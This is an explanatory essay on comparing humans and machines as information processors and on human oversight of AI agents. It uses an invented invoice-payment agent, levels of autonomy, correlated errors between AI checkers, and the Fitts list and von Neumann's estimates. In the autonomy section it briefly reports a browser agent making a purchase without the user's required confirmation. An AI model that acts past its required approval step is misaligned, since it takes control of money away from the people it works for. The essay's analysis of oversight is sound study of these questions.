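# Humans and machines compared as information processors: memory, reliability, fatigue, speed and precision, and what follows for human oversight

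## What is compared and how it is measured

Engineers and psychologists have compared humans and machines as information processors since the 1950s. They compare how much each can remember, how fast each decides, how exact the results are, how each recovers from its own errors and how long each can keep going. The comparisons are mostly meant to help designers of systems such as aircraft, control rooms and payment systems decide which tasks to give to people, which to machines and which to both, a choice engineers call function allocation. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) traces the debate to a National Research Council committee that in 1951, ahead of work on a national air traffic control system, listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people (the Fitts list). When a machine takes over a task, a person often still has to supervise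 it, so the comparisons also bear on how much that person can realistically notice and correct.

In an invented example, an accounts department pays suppliers' invoices with the help of an AI agent. The agent is a learned model, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data, and it works through a task in many steps using tools such as a browser or a database. It reads an invoice, finds the matching purchase order, looks up the supplier's bank details and proposes a payment, which a clerk approves or rejects. The risk of a wrong payment is real. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on simulated customer-service tasks involving refunds and bookings, and incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models.

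The clerk's job is an example of human oversight, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. The paper describes three forms of oversight, each more demanding than the last. In handover, the clerk takes over when the agent cannot process an invoice. In error detection, she spots a wrong proposal and overrides it. In synergy, she overrides selectively enough that she and the agent together do better than either would alone. Which of these she can achieve depends on her own and the agent's memory, self-repair, fatigue, decision speed and precision.

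### Five properties and their measures

Memory needs two measures, capacity and recall. For a person, the relevant capacity is often working memory, the few items she can hold in mind and use at once. For a language model, it is the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at one time. Recall is the share of stored items that come back correctly when the task calls for them, after a stated delay or a stated amount of other material. A working database returns what someone put into it, so storing an item nearly guarantees recall, but people and learned models can hold information and still fail to use it. For example, a supplier's whole contract may fit in an agent's context window while a discount clause on page 40 has no effect on the amount the agent proposes. Omissions and inventions also need separate counts. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering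 for AI Systems*, mention a consultancy's report to the Australian government with apparent AI-generated errors, including references to works that do not exist. Measuring capacity would not have revealed the risk of such errors.

Self-repair means noticing and correcting one's own errors or faults without outside help. Its measures are the share of errors that the person or machine corrects before they take effect and the time this takes. Reliability engineers already record the mean time to detect a failure and the mean time to repair it. A fair test also counts the correct answers that a second look turns into wrong ones. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and passes the case to a human. Such escalation is good behaviour, but it is not self-repair, because it uses that person's time and attention.

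Fatigue appears as a rise in errors or response times the longer a person works on a task of constant difficulty. In monitoring tasks, psychologists call the decline in detecting rare signals over time the vigilance decrement. A learned model has no muscles and does not need sleep, but its error rate may still change as a task gets longer and its context fills up. It therefore makes sense to plot a model's errors against both the amount of work in the current session and elapsed time, and to reserve the word "fatigue" for people.

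Decision speed is the time between a case becoming available and a committed decision. A figure for speed means little without the error rate at that speed, since the clerk can clear her queue in a minute by approving everything. According to Cummings, every human has a neuromuscular lag of about half a second, while an aircraft's flight computer responds in microseconds. That difference applies to control loops, but an AI agent that consults several databases and writes out its reasoning may well take longer to process an invoice than the clerk takes to glance at the total.

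Exactness depends on how finely an output is specified, whether it is correct, and whether it repeats. An amount given to the cent, such as 1,204.37 euros, can still be wrong on every attempt. Rabanser and colleagues measure repeatability separately from correctness. They run each task several times, take the share p of runs that succeed, and score the task at (2p − 1)². Five successes in five runs score 1, and four in five score 0.36. No successes also score 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so a buyer who looks only at this score could choose such an agent.

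Reliability results from the other properties. It is the probability that a task of stated length ends without an uncorrected error, so measuring it requires specifying the length and what counts as an error. Pan and colleagues add the operating conditions, such as the kinds of input and the tools available. Rabanser and colleagues use the word more broadly, for a profile of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety that they deliberately keep independent of accuracy, so an agent can score well on much of the profile and still make many mistakes.

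### Two kinds of machine

Many statements about what "machines" do well date from a time when the machine was an autopilot or a calculator. The chapter *Automation* (2003) in the FAA's human factors design standard defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to perform. This definition is too broad for the present comparison because it covers both a thermostat and a language model. Conventional automation follows rules that its designers wrote, whereas a learned model follows regularities that it acquired in training.

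The claim that machines are exact and do not tire is about conventional automation. In Cummings's version of the 1951 list, the machine is ideal for consistent, repetitive action, while learning and fatigue make the human unreliable. Her examples are conventional systems: aircraft that land themselves at any hour, and driverless mining trucks so predictable that their programmers have to add some variation to stop them wearing ruts into the road. Even for such systems, she says that automation carries out a procedure more consistently than any human provided that it has selected the right procedure, which depends on its sensors.

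A learned model does not get tired, but it does not follow that it is consistent. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, to zero wherever the model allowed it, and repeated runs of the same task still gave different results. They point to causes such as rounding in parallel arithmetic and changing server load. Rewording a request can also change the result, so an agent may handle "cancel my subscription" but fail on "end my plan". Learned models are also harder to inspect. Pan and colleagues note that older expert systems exposed their reasoning as explicit rules, whereas a generative model produces a chain of intermediate statements that may be unsound, or unfaithful to the process behind the answer, even when the answer is right.

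Performance can also change over longer periods. A calculator that passes a test in January will still pass it in June, but evidence about an AI agent holds only for the configuration tested. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever the model, the prompt or a tool changes.

The accounts department has both kinds of machine in one system. If the agent passes the figures to a calculator, the addition is exact. But the learned model reads those figures from a scanned invoice, and exact addition doesn't correct any it misreads.

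### In the loop, on the loop, and the ten levels

The clerk who must approve each payment is in the loop, because the system cannot act until a person has made or approved the decision. She would be on the loop if the agent paid by itself while she watched a screen and could stop it. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) introduced a finer scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) applied it to automation in general in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The table paraphrases the ten levels as Cummings gives them and adds the clerk's role at each level.

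| Level | What the computer does | Position of the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the human decides and acts | In the loop |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
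| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | On the loop, if she can recall the payment |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | On the loop only while she keeps asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its own program selects this | Barely on the loop |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the human | Outside it |

Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the human doesn't respond. If a clerk is at lunch, a payment waits for her at level 5 but goes out without her at level 6, where inattention can lose money rather than just cause a delay.

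One number rarely describes a whole system. Cummings explains that Parasuraman and colleagues applied the levels to perception, cognition and action as well as to decisions. The payment agent may be at level 5 for deciding and near level 10 for reading the invoice. In that case the clerk formally has the final decision, but she approves a summary without ever seeing its source. Critics object that the scale divides authority between human and computer and covers little of how they might work together. Cummings calls it imperfect and says it was never meant as a rigid design rule.

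A system does not always operate at its intended level of autonomy. Rabanser and colleagues cite a purchase that Operator, OpenAI's browser-using agent, made without the user's required confirmation. For that transaction, a system designed for level 5 on the scale behaved like one at level 7 or above. They argue that systems should be more reliable the more autonomous they are, because an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work but unacceptable when no one does.

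### The arithmetic of long runs

If each step of a task succeeds with probability p and steps fail independently, a run of n steps has probability p^n of being free of errors. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time therefore has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without error. The chance drops below one half at the 69th step. To complete 99% of 100-step runs without error, the system could make only about one error in 10,000 steps.

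Whether this figure matters depends on the work. In a batch of 100 separate payments, one wrong payment doesn't affect the other 99, so the manager may need only the expected number of errors, which is one per batch. In a chain where each step uses the previous result, an early error can spoil everything after it.

It is also hard to know p. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three models read official hazard statements for nine chemicals from saved web pages, ten times per chemical. The best model made no errors in 90 runs. With so few runs, its failure rate could still be as high as 3.6% by their method, and at that rate the chance of getting every answer right falls below one half after 19 substances. They add that repeated runs on nine chemicals are not independent trials, so even this range is probably too narrow.

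If a clerk checks the agent's payments and catches 80% of the errors, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.2%. The probability of a faultless batch of 100 becomes 0.998^100, or about 82%. A checked batch can be about five times as long as an unchecked one with the same reliability. This is the simplest argument for human review, and it is strong as long as its assumptions hold.

One assumption is that the clerk introduces no errors herself, but she may reject a correct payment or mistype an amount. Tunctürk and colleagues treat the rule that combines several models' answers as a component that can fail, and they note that a human reviewer would enter the calculation in the same way. If the combining component fails with probability v and the rest of the system with probability f, the whole fails with probability v + (1 − v)f, which can never be less than v. A clerk who catches 80% of the agent's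 errors and introduces none leaves 82% of batches faultless. If she also spoils one payment in 200, that share falls to about 50%. If she spoils one in 100, it falls to 30%, which is lower than it would be without her.

The other assumption is that the clerk's errors are independent of the agent's, and it is harder to notice when this one fails. The 80% has to hold for the errors that this agent makes. The clerk may catch 80% of ordinary errors but none of the ones the agent makes for reasons that also mislead her, such as when a forged invoice deceives them both.

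| Share of the agent's errors that the clerk cannot see | Errors left per payment | Faultless batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20% | 82% |
| 25% | 0.40% | 67% |
| 50% | 0.60% | 55% |
| 90% | 0.92% | 40% |
| 100% | 1.00% | 37% |

In the last row the clerk contributes nothing, although a test on ordinary errors would still put her at 80%.

When the checker is another AI system, its errors can overlap heavily with those of the system it checks. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, tested pairs of agents in which one hands its work to the other, over 18,000 missions with fixed scoring rules. When the two agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. If the copies fail equally often, each fails on about 95% of the missions where the other does. The study tested handovers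 rather than reviews, so it does not directly measure what a checker would catch, but a reviewer whose failures overlapped this much would stop about one error in twenty.

Replacing the second copy with a different model weakened the link, but choosing one from another vendor did not weaken it significantly further. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the developer mattered more. Models from the same developer or with the same base architecture shared more errors, as did models that were individually accurate. The results need not conflict, because the earlier study used a different measure, how often two models agree when both are wrong. The finding on accuracy suggests that buying two better models may not solve the problem.

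Adding checkers helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for n judges with equal correlation r, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), gives the same answer. With r at 0.21, the result stays below 4.8 however many judges are added.

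Dependence between errors can also make joint failures less common. In the chemical test, if errors had been independent, the two weaker models would both have failed on a substance with several hazard statements in about three runs. This can have happened at most once, because it would also have defeated the majority vote, which failed only once in 70 runs. One model's failures all came from a single substance. A checker whose weak points differ from the agent's catches more of the agent's errors than a calculation assuming independence predicts, which is a reason to include a human.

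The human's advantage is easy to lose, however. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model that presents it as current, and a technician who accepts it. The resulting action is wrong, though no single component appears to have failed. The payment clerk is in the same position if she sees only the agent's summary of the invoice. Even with the original invoice open on her second screen, she may accept a wrong summary because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. An 80% catch rate can be used in the calculation only if someone has measured it on the agent's own errors, while the clerk worked from her normal screen at her normal pace.

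## Expert lists and theoretical estimates

The best-known comparison of people and machines rests on expert judgement rather than measured catch rates. It appears in Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, as part of a plan for psychological research. The ten authors, all psychologists, worked for the Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning the future US air traffic control system. They interviewed controllers, studied existing proposals and wrote their first draft during ten days in August 1950. More than 25 other specialists contributed suggestions and criticism.

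The board could aim for a fully automatic system, with people serving mainly as monitors. Or it could leave primary responsibility with human controllers and give them better data and displays. The psychologists drew up the Fitts list to help with this choice.

### The eleven statements

| Ahead in 1951 | Ability | Label in the report's summary |
|---|---|---|
| People | Sensing very faint light or sound | Detection |
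| People | Recognising patterns in what they see or hear | Perception |
| People | Improvising and changing procedure as needed | Improvisation |
| People | Keeping a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part when it matters | Long-term storage |
| People | Reasoning from particular cases to a general rule | Induction |
| People | Exercising judgement | "Memory" |
| Machines | Reacting quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly and exactly | Speed; power |
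| Machines | Repeating routine tasks | Routinization |
| Machines | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely | Short-term storage |
| Machines | Reasoning deductively, including calculation | Deduction |
| Machines | Doing many different things at once | Simultaneous operations |

There are twelve labels because the summary separates speed from power. It also has "memory" where the full list has judgement.

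All eleven statements concern the machines of 1951. Fitts and colleagues wrote of "present-day machines" and added that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later. They noted that computers already beat people at deductive reasoning, but that no one had built a machine that could reason inductively. A learned model generalises from examples, so that observation no longer holds. Only a test on a particular job can show whether such a model does this better than a person.

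The authors regarded the list as provisional, though some engineers used it as a design rule. The authors' first research objective was to determine the relative abilities of people and machines, because engineers had few rules for deciding when a machine would do a job better. They asked for norms of human performance, data on how much individuals differ, and measures for meaningfully comparing people with a particular machine.

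The list covers memory and speed directly, but it touches on fatigue only through routine work and on precision only through force and calculation. It has no entry for self-repair, which is a little surprising because the report's foreword, by committee chairman Morris Viteles, begins with that ability. Viteles quotes an early nineteenth-century textbook of applied mechanics that ranks the worker above all other instruments because he observes and corrects himself.

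The entry on short-term storage treats forgetting as a strength. A calculator cleared after one sum can't carry a figure into the next, whereas a clerk may type the previous supplier's account number from habit. A language model doesn't automatically have the calculator's advantage. If it processes a batch of invoices in one session, the earlier ones stay in its context window unless the designers clear it.

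### The warnings of 1951

In the same report, Fitts and colleagues also urged great caution in assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and take over when these break down. They argued that controllers cannot decide intelligently in an emergency unless they understand the traffic at that moment and have understood it for a short time before. They therefore wanted people to have active roles, to keep them alert, informed and in practice. Pilots who rely too much on the autopilot may lose some skill in manual control, and those who routinely use automatic landing equipment may lose some skill in landing by hand.

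The payment clerk could face the same difficulty. Suppose the AI agent has matched every invoice for a year and then fails on the last day of a month. She takes over a queue she hasn't followed, using a procedure she hasn't practised. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" made such difficulties famous.

The psychologists also suggested reversing the roles, so that machines would monitor people and stop them from making dangerous mistakes. In the accounts department, the clerk would prepare each payment herself and software would block any transfer to an unknown bank account. This would keep her active and leave the continuous checking to the software.

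In 1951 the warnings, like the list, were informed judgements, not settled findings. Viteles expected some readers to dispute the view that people are extremely poor monitors, and he pointed out that experiments could decide the question.

Fitts and colleagues had another reason not to rank people and machines once and for all. Both tend to break down when overloaded, but they may do so differently, and people may cope better where flexibility helps. The group therefore recommended tests to breakdown, which raise the load until the system fails. One system may do slightly better than another in light traffic but collapse in heavy traffic, while the other still handles part of the work. A person who gets through less work than an automatic system on an ordinary day may do better in a disaster. For the payment agent, a fair comparison would include the busiest day of the month and a day when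 the supplier database is down.

### Error correction enters the list

Later authors rewrote the list, often keeping its old name. Cummings's table, captioned "Fitts' list", compares eight attributes, and several entries differ from the 1951 statements. In its memory entry, for instance, machines are ideal for literal reproduction and people are better with principles and strategies, whereas the original list includes storing very large amounts of information for a long time among people's strengths.

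Her table also includes the entry missing from the original. For reasoning, it describes machines as fast and accurate but poor at correcting errors, and people as slow but accurate and good at correcting errors. These are again judgements, without counts of errors made or corrected.

This entry is consistent with Cummings's description of autopilots because the two concern different kinds of error. Keeping an aircraft on its heading means comparing the intended state with the actual one and removing the difference, which Cummings says automation does far better than people. An autopilot corrects deviations in quantities that its designers chose and its sensors measure. If a sensor gives a false reading, the autopilot steers towards a wrong value. Someone or something has to doubt the measurement to notice this, which requires a second source of information and a reason to consult it.

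Cummings prefers to divide work between humans and machines using a scale of behaviour rather than a list of attributes. She takes three steps from the engineer Jens Rasmussen: skills, which are practised and nearly automatic; rules, which require choosing the right procedure; and knowledge, which means planning with a mental model of the situation. She adds a fourth, expertise, which comes from using knowledge under very different conditions. The human's relative strength grows along this scale and with uncertainty, while automation does best where uncertainty is low and sensors are reliable. Paying a regular supplier's standard invoice is close to the skills end, while judging whether an email about that supplier's new bank details is genuine is much closer to expertise. Both may arrive in the same queue, so a single allocation for "paying invoices" will probably be wrong for one of them.

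### Von Neumann on speed and precision

The mathematician John von Neumann took a different approach in *The Computer & the Brain* (1958). He started from the components, comparing nerve cells with the vacuum tubes and transistors of his day. His estimates are theoretical, but he showed his reasoning, so readers can see which assumptions produce which results.

A nerve cell passes a pulse to the next cell in a few ten-thousandths of a second, but after firing it needs about 0.015 seconds before it can respond normally again. Von Neumann considered this recovery time the more meaningful measure of speed, and he included recovery in the figures for artificial switches too. Tubes and transistors in large computers needed 10^-6 to 10^-7 seconds, which made them 10^4 to 10^5 times faster than nerve cells. If he had used only the nerve cell's time for passing on a pulse, the factor would have been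 a few hundred to a few thousand.

The nerve cell was 10^8 to 10^9 times better in volume and in energy use. Von Neumann divided this advantage by the machine's advantage in speed and concluded that, for equal size or energy, natural components perform about 10^4 times as many actions in the same time. He therefore expected brains to do many things in parallel and computers to do them mostly one after another. He added that the division is fully valid only if the work can be done in parallel, because a step that needs an earlier result has to wait for it.

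We therefore can't work out from these figures how long a decision takes. A clerk may recognise a familiar supplier's invoice at a glance, with many nerve cells working at once. Adding up its 200 lines takes a long chain of steps, which a computer completes much faster than she does.

Ratios of this kind also need a date, mainly because machines keep improving. In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann put the vacuum tube's speed advantage at a factor of about 5,000, which he cut to 2,000 because tubes in computers rarely ran at full duty. The later increase came from a longer estimate of the nerve cell's recovery time, faster switches, and dropping that discount. *The Tortoise and the (Soft)ware*, a review of 100 years of research on human performance, contrasts the rapid improvement of digital components with human information processing, which has stayed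 relatively fixed.

Von Neumann gave twelve decimal digits as the typical precision of a large digital computer. This is far more than most scientific data justify, but long calculations need the extra digits because errors accumulate. If rounding errors are random, N operations multiply the error of a single operation by about the square root of N. A fast machine of the 1950s could perform about 10^10 operations in 48 hours, which would multiply the error by about 10^5. Later steps can also amplify errors from earlier ones. If each of 425 successive operations increases an error by 5%, the error grows by a factor of 1.05^425, or about 10^9, enough to reduce twelve good digits to three.

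Nerves represent the strength of a stimulus by how often they fire, usually 50 to 200 times a second. Von Neumann estimated that this allows a precision of only two or three decimal digits. No known computer could do complicated work with so little precision, so he inferred that the brain must use shorter chains of operations than ordinary mathematics does.

Low precision comes with a high tolerance for faults. Von Neumann explained in the lecture that sending a number of about a million by counting takes a million pulses, while binary digits would need only about 20. Losing one pulse, however, changes the number by only a millionth. A single wrong digit can cause a much larger error, in written amounts as well as in binary. If someone paying a supplier misreads the first digit of 1,204.37 euros as a 9, the supplier receives 8,000 euros too much.

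The precision of a component doesn't determine the precision of the finished work. A clerk with a pencil can add sums correctly to the cent even though her nerve cells are imprecise, because written digits give her an exact notation.

### How much a person could remember

Von Neumann admitted that nobody knew where or how the nervous system stores memories. He therefore estimated its capacity from its input. A standard receptor, meaning a nerve cell that responds to stimuli such as light or pressure, accepts about 14 distinct impressions per second, which he counted as 14 bits. He assumed 10^10 nerve cells, treated every one of them as a receptor, and took a life of 60 years, or about 2 × 10^9 seconds:

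14 × 10^10 bits per second × 2 × 10^9 seconds = 2.8 × 10^20 bits

In today's units this is about 35 million terabytes. A computer of the 1950s usually had a memory of 10^5 to 10^6 bits, or at most 125 kilobytes. By this estimate, a person's memory was more than 10^14 times larger.

The result depends on von Neumann's assumption that impressions may leave the centre of attention but are never truly erased. He mentioned "some evidence" for this without describing it. The calculation therefore treats the sum of a lifetime's input as the required store. If every impression lasted exactly one day, a store of about 1.2 × 10^16 bits would be enough, about 23,000 times smaller than his estimate.

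Other assumptions push the figure up. The calculation counts each impression as new information, even when the scene doesn't change, so a clerk who looked at the same wall for an hour would store about 50,000 impressions of it per receptor. It also assumes the same rate day and night for 60 years.

In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer based his estimate of human memory on memory tests. Such tests count only what a person has stored and can still remember, so this method has to give a smaller figure than one that counts all input. It also comes closer to measuring what a supervisor needs, which is recall rather than capacity.

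### How organisms and machines deal with faults

In his lecture, von Neumann also compared how organisms and machines respond when a component fails. A person's nerve cells together fire about 10^20 times in a normal lifetime. He said that the organism can correct every malfunction in all that activity without significant outside help. This is too strong, but organisms, unlike the machines he compared them with, can keep working despite faults and repair the damage later.

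Engineers of the time did the opposite with computers. They tried to make every error as conspicuous as possible, then stopped to find and replace the faulty component. They found it by repeatedly dividing the machine into parts until they had isolated the one that failed, a method that works well only if there is a single fault. They had good reason to hurry. Von Neumann estimated that a typical problem could require 10^12 operations, while an excellent telephone relay failed about once in 10^9. At that rate, a computer would make about a thousand errors per problem, and many of them could spoil the whole result.

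He attributed this caution to ignorance. Engineers did not yet know how to build a computer that would work reliably despite faults, and a machine that had begun to malfunction would probably get worse. They have since learned a good deal about this. In his foreword to the 2012 edition of *The Computer & the Brain*, Ray Kurzweil describes the simplest method, which is to send each binary digit three times and take a majority vote. If each copy arrives correctly 90% of the time and errors are independent, the vote is right 97.2% of the time. More efficient codes let a scratched disc play normally. At the component level, machines are therefore no longer poor at correcting errors.

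But repairing a component is different from noticing a mistake in one's work. A person with healthy nerve cells can still hold a false belief. Von Neumann's account of self-repair in organisms therefore gives little support to the claim in Cummings's table that people are good at correcting errors in reasoning. Supporting that claim requires evidence from people at work.

The lecture is more useful for another reason, because a supervisor depends on errors being conspicuous. A calculator asked to divide by zero shows an error message. A learned model that misreads an invoice may return a wrong amount in the usual format, so nothing on the clerk's screen looks wrong. The error is as inconspicuous as a fault in an organism, but there may be no mechanism to correct it.

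### Objections to the comparison

In 1963 Nehemiah Jordan accepted that the facts in the Fitts list and its variants were correct, but he rejected the comparison. He argued that if we describe a person in the same terms as a machine, we can replace the person with a machine, so the comparison leads to designing people out of the system. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, by De Winter and Dodou, also quotes a later version of this argument by the psychologist James Reason. He presents it as a paradox in which a machine should perform any task that we can describe exactly, and every other task has to rely on a human's ill-defined flexibility.

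Von Neumann made part of this argument in his 1948 lecture. He reported a theorem by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts that a finite network of idealised nerve cells can produce any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in words. But he doubted that anyone could write such a description for an ability like seeing that two shapes are alike, and he suggested that the wiring of the visual brain might itself be the simplest description.

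Conventional automation faced a serious obstacle when nobody could spell out how people do a task. Developers of learned models get round this by training, so Jordan's worry now applies to work that once seemed safe from it.

Jordan instead proposed that designers treat people and machines as complementary and combine them, because people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are the reverse. Cummings gives the example of the 2009 ditching of a US Airways aircraft in the Hudson River. The captain decided to land on the water, and the flight-control system helped hold the aircraft at a glide speed and pitch that pilots find difficult to maintain.

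Alphonse Chapanis, who wrote the 1951 report with nine others, was among the list's critics by 1965. De Winter and Dodou cite him among those who consider the list outdated because machines have overtaken people in more categories, and among those who object that it omits factors such as economics, job satisfaction, fatigue, individual differences and social values. An accounts department may well automate a task because the software is cheaper, even if the clerk does it better. Other critics noted that people and machines may both be good or both be bad at a task, and that designers can let the allocation change with the workload.

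In 2002, Sidney Dekker and David Woods raised the objection with the greatest consequences for oversight. They attacked what an earlier paper had called the "substitution myth", the idea that a designer can replace a person with a machine in one part of a system and leave the rest unchanged. They argued that using a computer's strength to remove a human weakness also creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often ones that nobody expected. When an accounts department buys an agent, for example, the clerk who used to match invoices now judges the matches it proposes. That is a different job, and the manager can't tell from her old error rate how well she will do it. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how people and automation can work together as a team, rather than "who does what".

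Hoffman, Feltovich and colleagues published a replacement for the Fitts list, the "Un-Fitts list", in *A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym* (2002). They objected that the original list concentrates on human shortcomings and encourages designers to compensate for them.

| Topic | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Low sensitivity, limited to the categories built into them | High sensitivity, guided by knowledge and attention |
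| Change and anomalies | Recognise only what those categories allow | Recognise them well |
| Adaptation | Low, limited by fixed goals | High, driven by goals |
| Models of the world | No awareness that the model is itself part of the world | Awareness that it is |

The list also covers what people and machines need from each other. Machines need people to keep them aligned with the context, to stabilise them when the world changes and to repair their categories. People build machines to stay informed about events, to correct their perceptions and to act on changing situations. This describes the clerk's work better than the 1951 statements do. When a supplier merges with another company, for example, she has to tell the system that two names now mean one account.

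However, the Un-Fitts list is also a set of expert judgements, so it is the same kind of evidence as the original. Its claim that people recognise anomalies well also fits poorly with the 1951 warning about human monitors. Both can be true if people notice anomalies while actively doing the work but miss them after hours of watching, which experiments can test.

### The defence, and Fitts's second thoughts

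About sixty years after the list appeared, de Winter and Dodou defended it as a scientific theory. They say it was meant to explain or predict which functions designers automate, not to guide engineering decisions. They judge it by six criteria used for models in cognitive science: plausibility, explanatory adequacy, interpretability, simplicity, descriptive adequacy and generalisability. They argue that the list does well because it captures the main regularity of automation, that designers automate a function when the machine performs it better. More detailed models often apply only to special cases, such as when to delay messages to a car driver, and many have been tested only in laboratories.

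They also reply to Dekker and Woods that theories of complementarity offer useful insight but no explicit answer on whether to automate a given function, and that these theories are hard to test. The complaint is fair, because an accounts manager who is told that the agent should be a "team player" still has to decide who approves the payments.

Fitts and colleagues themselves observed that machines excel in the kinds of work that society had already given them. If existing automation helped to shape the list, its agreement with that automation is only a weak test of the claim that the list describes actual practice. A theory that explains past decisions also doesn't tell a designer whether the next one is wise, yet many engineers have used the list to judge that. A 1997 review of practitioners' views, cited by de Winter and Dodou, still found the list to be the most widely used technique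 for allocating functions.

Their case that the list has lasted also needs updating. They acknowledged that computers had overtaken people in some perceptual and cognitive tasks, such as chess and, under certain conditions, face recognition. But they saw the human's role in highly automated systems as perceiving patterns, reasoning inductively and improvising, in line with the 1951 statements, and learned models are now candidates for all three.

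Defenders of the Fitts list have a stronger case when they defend the report as a whole. The report described the problems of takeover, lost skill and passive monitoring decades before computers became common in control rooms. The list itself omits these problems, and critics often treat them as things it overlooked.

By 1962, Fitts himself thought less of the list. He wrote that he had fallen into the trap of trying to make one and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". He had also noticed the paradox that Jordan published a year later. If we understood how a person performs a function, he argued, we would have a mathematical model and could presumably build a machine that performs it as well or better. If we can't build the machine, it is because we don't understand the psychology. On this view, the human half of the list consists of functions that psychologists had not yet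 explained, and it could shrink as they explained more, even if people's abilities stayed the same.

### What respondents believed in 2015

In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, De Winter and Hancock (2015) examined whether people still agreed with the list. They presented its eleven statements to 249 engineering students on a master's course and to 2,948 respondents from 103 countries, recruited through a crowdsourcing service. For each statement, respondents indicated whether humans surpass machines or machines surpass humans.

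Respondents thought that machines now surpass people in detection, perception and long-term memory, reversing three of the 1951 statements. De Winter and Hancock add that the 1951 authors had anticipated some of these disagreements in their report.

The survey measured beliefs and did not test anyone on tasks such as detecting a faint signal or recalling a fact, so it contains no error rates or response times. The word "machine" is also ambiguous. On long-term memory, one respondent may have been thinking of a database and another of a robot. "Surpass" could likewise mean faster, more accurate or cheaper.

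The large number of respondents doesn't solve this either. A bigger sample gives a more exact estimate of what such people believe, but they can all be wrong in the same way if they draw on the same news stories and experience with phones. The answers were also collected before large language models were widely used, so they don't show what people would now say about induction or judgement.

Beliefs still matter in supervision because they influence how closely someone checks. A clerk who is convinced that machines perceive better than she does has less reason to open the original invoice. Whether she is right depends on how often this agent misreads this kind of invoice and how often she would.

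## Laboratory measurements of human memory, decision speed and fatigue

Psychologists have measured human memory, speed and fatigue in laboratories for more than a century. They control what a person sees or hears, time each response and count the errors. A manager can rarely do this in an accounts department, but the laboratory tasks are much simpler than checking invoices.

### Seven items or four

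To measure working memory, an experimenter reads out a list of items and asks the participant to repeat it in order. The longest list the participant repeats correctly is their memory span. *The Tortoise and the (Soft)ware* compares ten such experiments with letters or digits, the earliest from 1916. The average span was 7.5 items. It fell by 0.007 items a year, which is less than one item in a century and probably reflects no real change.

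Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, first considered the idea that this limit is a fixed amount of information, measured in bits. One bit is enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities, and each further bit doubles the number of possibilities. A decimal digit carries 3.3 bits, so seven digits carry about 23. A word drawn at random from a list of 1,000 carries about 10 bits, so on this idea people could remember only two or three such words.

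An experiment by the psychologist Hayes ruled out the idea that memory span is limited to a fixed number of bits. Participants heard one item per second and then repeated the list. They could repeat about nine binary digits, which carry 9 bits in total, or about five words, which carry 50. Miller concluded that the span is limited by the number of chunks, or familiar units, almost regardless of how much information each contains.

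People can remember more by making each chunk larger. Miller describes how Sidney Smith trained himself to regroup binary digits in his head, for instance by storing 101 as 5. After long practice, Smith could repeat about 40 binary digits without error. Twenty other people studied such codes for only five or ten minutes and gained less than Miller had expected. Apparently the translation has to be almost automatic, because anyone who stops to think about one group loses part of the next.

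An experienced payment clerk may likewise store "the usual order from the usual supplier" as one chunk, while a trainee has to remember a name, an amount and a date. This frees some of the clerk's memory, but it may also make her slower to notice an order that differs slightly from the usual one.

Cowan (2001) argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* that people reach spans of seven with help from silent rehearsal and long-term memory. A person might repeat five items under her breath while holding three others in attention, and so recall eight. Experimenters can block rehearsal by having participants repeat a meaningless word or by showing more items at once than anyone has time to rehearse. The average is then three to five chunks, and individuals range from two to six.

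Cowan lists seven views that conflict with his. Some psychologists, for example, think that time rather than number limits short-term memory, and others think that each type of material has its own limit. His case depends partly on which experiments he includes. He excludes any in which participants might have combined items into larger chunks, but few researchers had measured chunks directly, so he usually had to infer their size from the experiment's design.

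He also leaves out tasks in which people must keep updating what they remember, such as comparing each new item with the one three places back. These tasks are hard even with three items. Supervision often involves this kind of updating, so a clerk following several payments at different stages may be able to keep track of fewer than four chunks.

In change-detection experiments, people look for a difference between two displays. Rensink writes in *Four-sight in Hindsight* that these experiments suggest a capacity of four items for detecting that something has changed, but only one for establishing that nothing has. A clerk who approves a payment does something close to the second task, because she has to satisfy herself that no field is wrong. However, Rensink doubts that these limits are necessarily those of central short-term memory, and an invoice stays on the screen for as long as the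 clerk needs it.

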